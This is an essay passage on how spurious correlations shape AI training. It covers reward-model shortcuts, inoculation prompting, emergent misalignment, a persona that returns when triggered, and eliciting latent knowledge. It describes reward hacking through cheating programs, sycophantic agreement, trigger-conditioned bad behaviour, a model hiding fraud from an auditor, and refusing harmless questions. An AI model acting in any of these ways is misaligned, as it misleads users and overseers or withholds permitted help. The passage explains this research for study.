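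Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and two units longer. A linear reward model that starts with both weights at zero will learn a weight *w* for accuracy and 2*w* for length. If a new answer is one unit more accurate than another but two units shorter, accuracy adds *w* to its relative score and length subtracts 4*w*. The more accurate answer therefore scores 3*w* lower, by the same calculation that led the classifier to label a white cat a dog.

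Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search for surface patterns on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. For safety questions, apologetic refusals perfectly predicted whether an answer was preferred or rejected in the examples where they occurred. In the part about staying on topic, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. Headings predicted the judgement for factual questions, and an instructive opening predicted it for mathematics. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

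This shows which shortcuts such data would reward, but the researchers didn't test whether any reward model had learned them. They cite earlier studies that linked reward to length and found a bias towards certain formatting. The refusals also show why a correlation may be harmless in the data but cause problems later. If every safety question in a training set is dangerous, "refuse" and "refuse dangerous requests" fit the preferences equally well. The empty cell is where harmless questions would go, and a chatbot that learned the wrong rule would refuse those too.

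Length is easier to correct than fur colour, because a program can measure it exactly and an engineer can pair answers of equal length. Tone is harder to match. Asking the judge which answer is more accurate, instead of which is better, does not change the labels if the preferred answer was the more accurate one in every pair.

### Two traits in every example

Engineers can also fine-tune a chatbot directly on sample answers, which have the same problem. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters.

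The researchers then added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the tests. This time the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were identical in both cases, so the added sentence determined which trait carried over. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

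The instruction probably works because it makes the unwanted trait unsurprising, which leaves little error for the model to learn from. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then cuts the pressure to learn Spanish to about a twentieth, while the capitals remain surprising. Fur colour made it harder to learn shape in the same way, but here the engineers use the effect deliberately.

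Tan and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect. So did a sentence describing the flawed code, but not a similar sentence that didn't mention the flaws. In another experiment, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. Telling it "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly instructing it to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

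*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same main title, included a task closer to the cats and dogs. A language model had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction during training that reviews about ambiance score higher restored most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse. The task was easier than the cats and dogs in one respect, because the model had to learn something about sentiment to tell a 3 from a 4.

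Another of their tasks concerned flattery. In every training sample, a user proposed a correct solution to a maths problem, and the answer praised the user and confirmed the solution. The samples therefore fitted both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree". Most training instructions that said the user was right, or told the model to behave as if the user were right, made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. But the wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

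The method can even make bad examples useful. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheated by passing one visible test and failing others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from a company's own reinforcement learning, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from such cheating by 75–90%.

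In all these cases, the engineers have to know which trait is unwanted and be able to describe it. Their description adds information that the sample answers lack, just as marking an irrelevant region of an image adds information that its label lacks.

### The trait that comes back

Inoculation also creates empty cells. Every training example contains both the instruction and the unwanted trait, so the examples don't show what the model should do after a similar instruction or the opposite one.

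In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested some of these cases. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time.

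When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The rate was also substantial after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Rates varied widely between models, but some models had evidently tied the trait to the instruction's form instead of its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction and reports a similar problem, since negating the instruction often still produced the bad behaviour.

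In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, it helped to train a model on answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 then behaved badly only when given the exact training instruction, and did so in about 12% of its answers, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. Not every model they tried benefited.

A more direct remedy is to fill some of the empty cells. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that 5% of the examples show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeat these clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training data, and pair them with varied instructions that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples keep the inoculation instruction. Across six pairs of traits, this method suppressed the unwanted trait better than ordinary inoculation and preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating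 the clean examples with the inoculation instruction helped less, so the varied instructions mattered too.

Repeating the 5% of clean examples suppressed the trait about as well as using 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. This is encouraging for an engineer with few white cats. However, accidentally including the unwanted trait among the clean examples brought much of it back, and the models still showed the trait when someone asked for it directly.

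Riché and colleagues address a different limit. A model can't follow an instruction to do something it has never learned, so they replace the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters. They first train the adapter on separate examples to produce the unwanted trait. They then attach it during the main training, keeping its parameters fixed, and remove it afterwards.

One test aimed to teach a model French without also teaching it a cipher. Every training answer was in French written in the cipher, so the model never saw an ordinary French word during this training. With the adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas ordinary inoculation failed to stop it from learning the cipher. Over nine such tests, adapters gave the best average balance between keeping one trait and suppressing the other, but the uncertainty was too large to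 say by how much.

### When the judge's belief is the label

Someone can tell a white cat from a dog, or a correct program from one that cheats. The problem is much harder when the people who supply the labels can't recognise a conflicting example. Suppose a model examines a company's accounts and makes statements about them, and an auditor labels each statement "true" or "false":

| | Auditor believes it | Auditor doesn't believe it |
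|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | labelled "true" | labelled "false" |
| **Statement is false** | labelled "true" | labelled "false" |

If the auditor makes no mistakes in training, only the top left and bottom right cells contain examples, so "say what is true" and "say what the auditor will believe" both fit every label. This resembles the grid of cats and dogs, but here adding examples to the other two cells favors the wrong rule, because the auditor labels them according to a mistaken belief, as if everyone labelled white cats as dogs. If the labels match the auditor's belief 99% of the time, each example in those cells multiplies the odds for the wrong rule by 99.

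This is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it as a choice between two kinds of model: a *direct translator*, which reports what it represents about the world, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. A human simulator would not report a fraud that the model had detected but the auditor had missed.

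Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge they don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It also cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who, without using truth labels, found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones.

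These results make a direct translator more plausible, but they don't show that anyone has found one. Researchers test such methods on questions whose answers they know, where the truth coincides with what a well-informed person believes. A direction that represented informed opinion would therefore pass the same test. To distinguish truth from informed opinion, researchers would need questions on which the model is right and well-informed people are wrong, and an independent way of confirming that the model is right.

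Researchers can create the disagreement artificially by hiding some of the accounts from one auditor and showing all of them to another. The second auditor's labels then reveal some of the first one's mistakes, which gives the model examples where the truth differs from what the first auditor believes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a broader version, in which the model learns from judgements of varying quality, each paired with a description of its quality. After training, engineers would ask the model for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. As in inoculation, the description accounts for the flaws in the weaker labels, so the model should be less likely to learn those flaws as its default behaviour.

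However, the training data never include the ideal evaluator's judgements. A model that has learned how judgements improve when evaluators read ten documents instead of one, and 100 instead of ten, could continue the trend until it reports all the information it has. It could also report what the best human auditor would say after reading every document. Both rules fit all the judgements people can supply, and they differ only on mistakes that no available auditor would catch.
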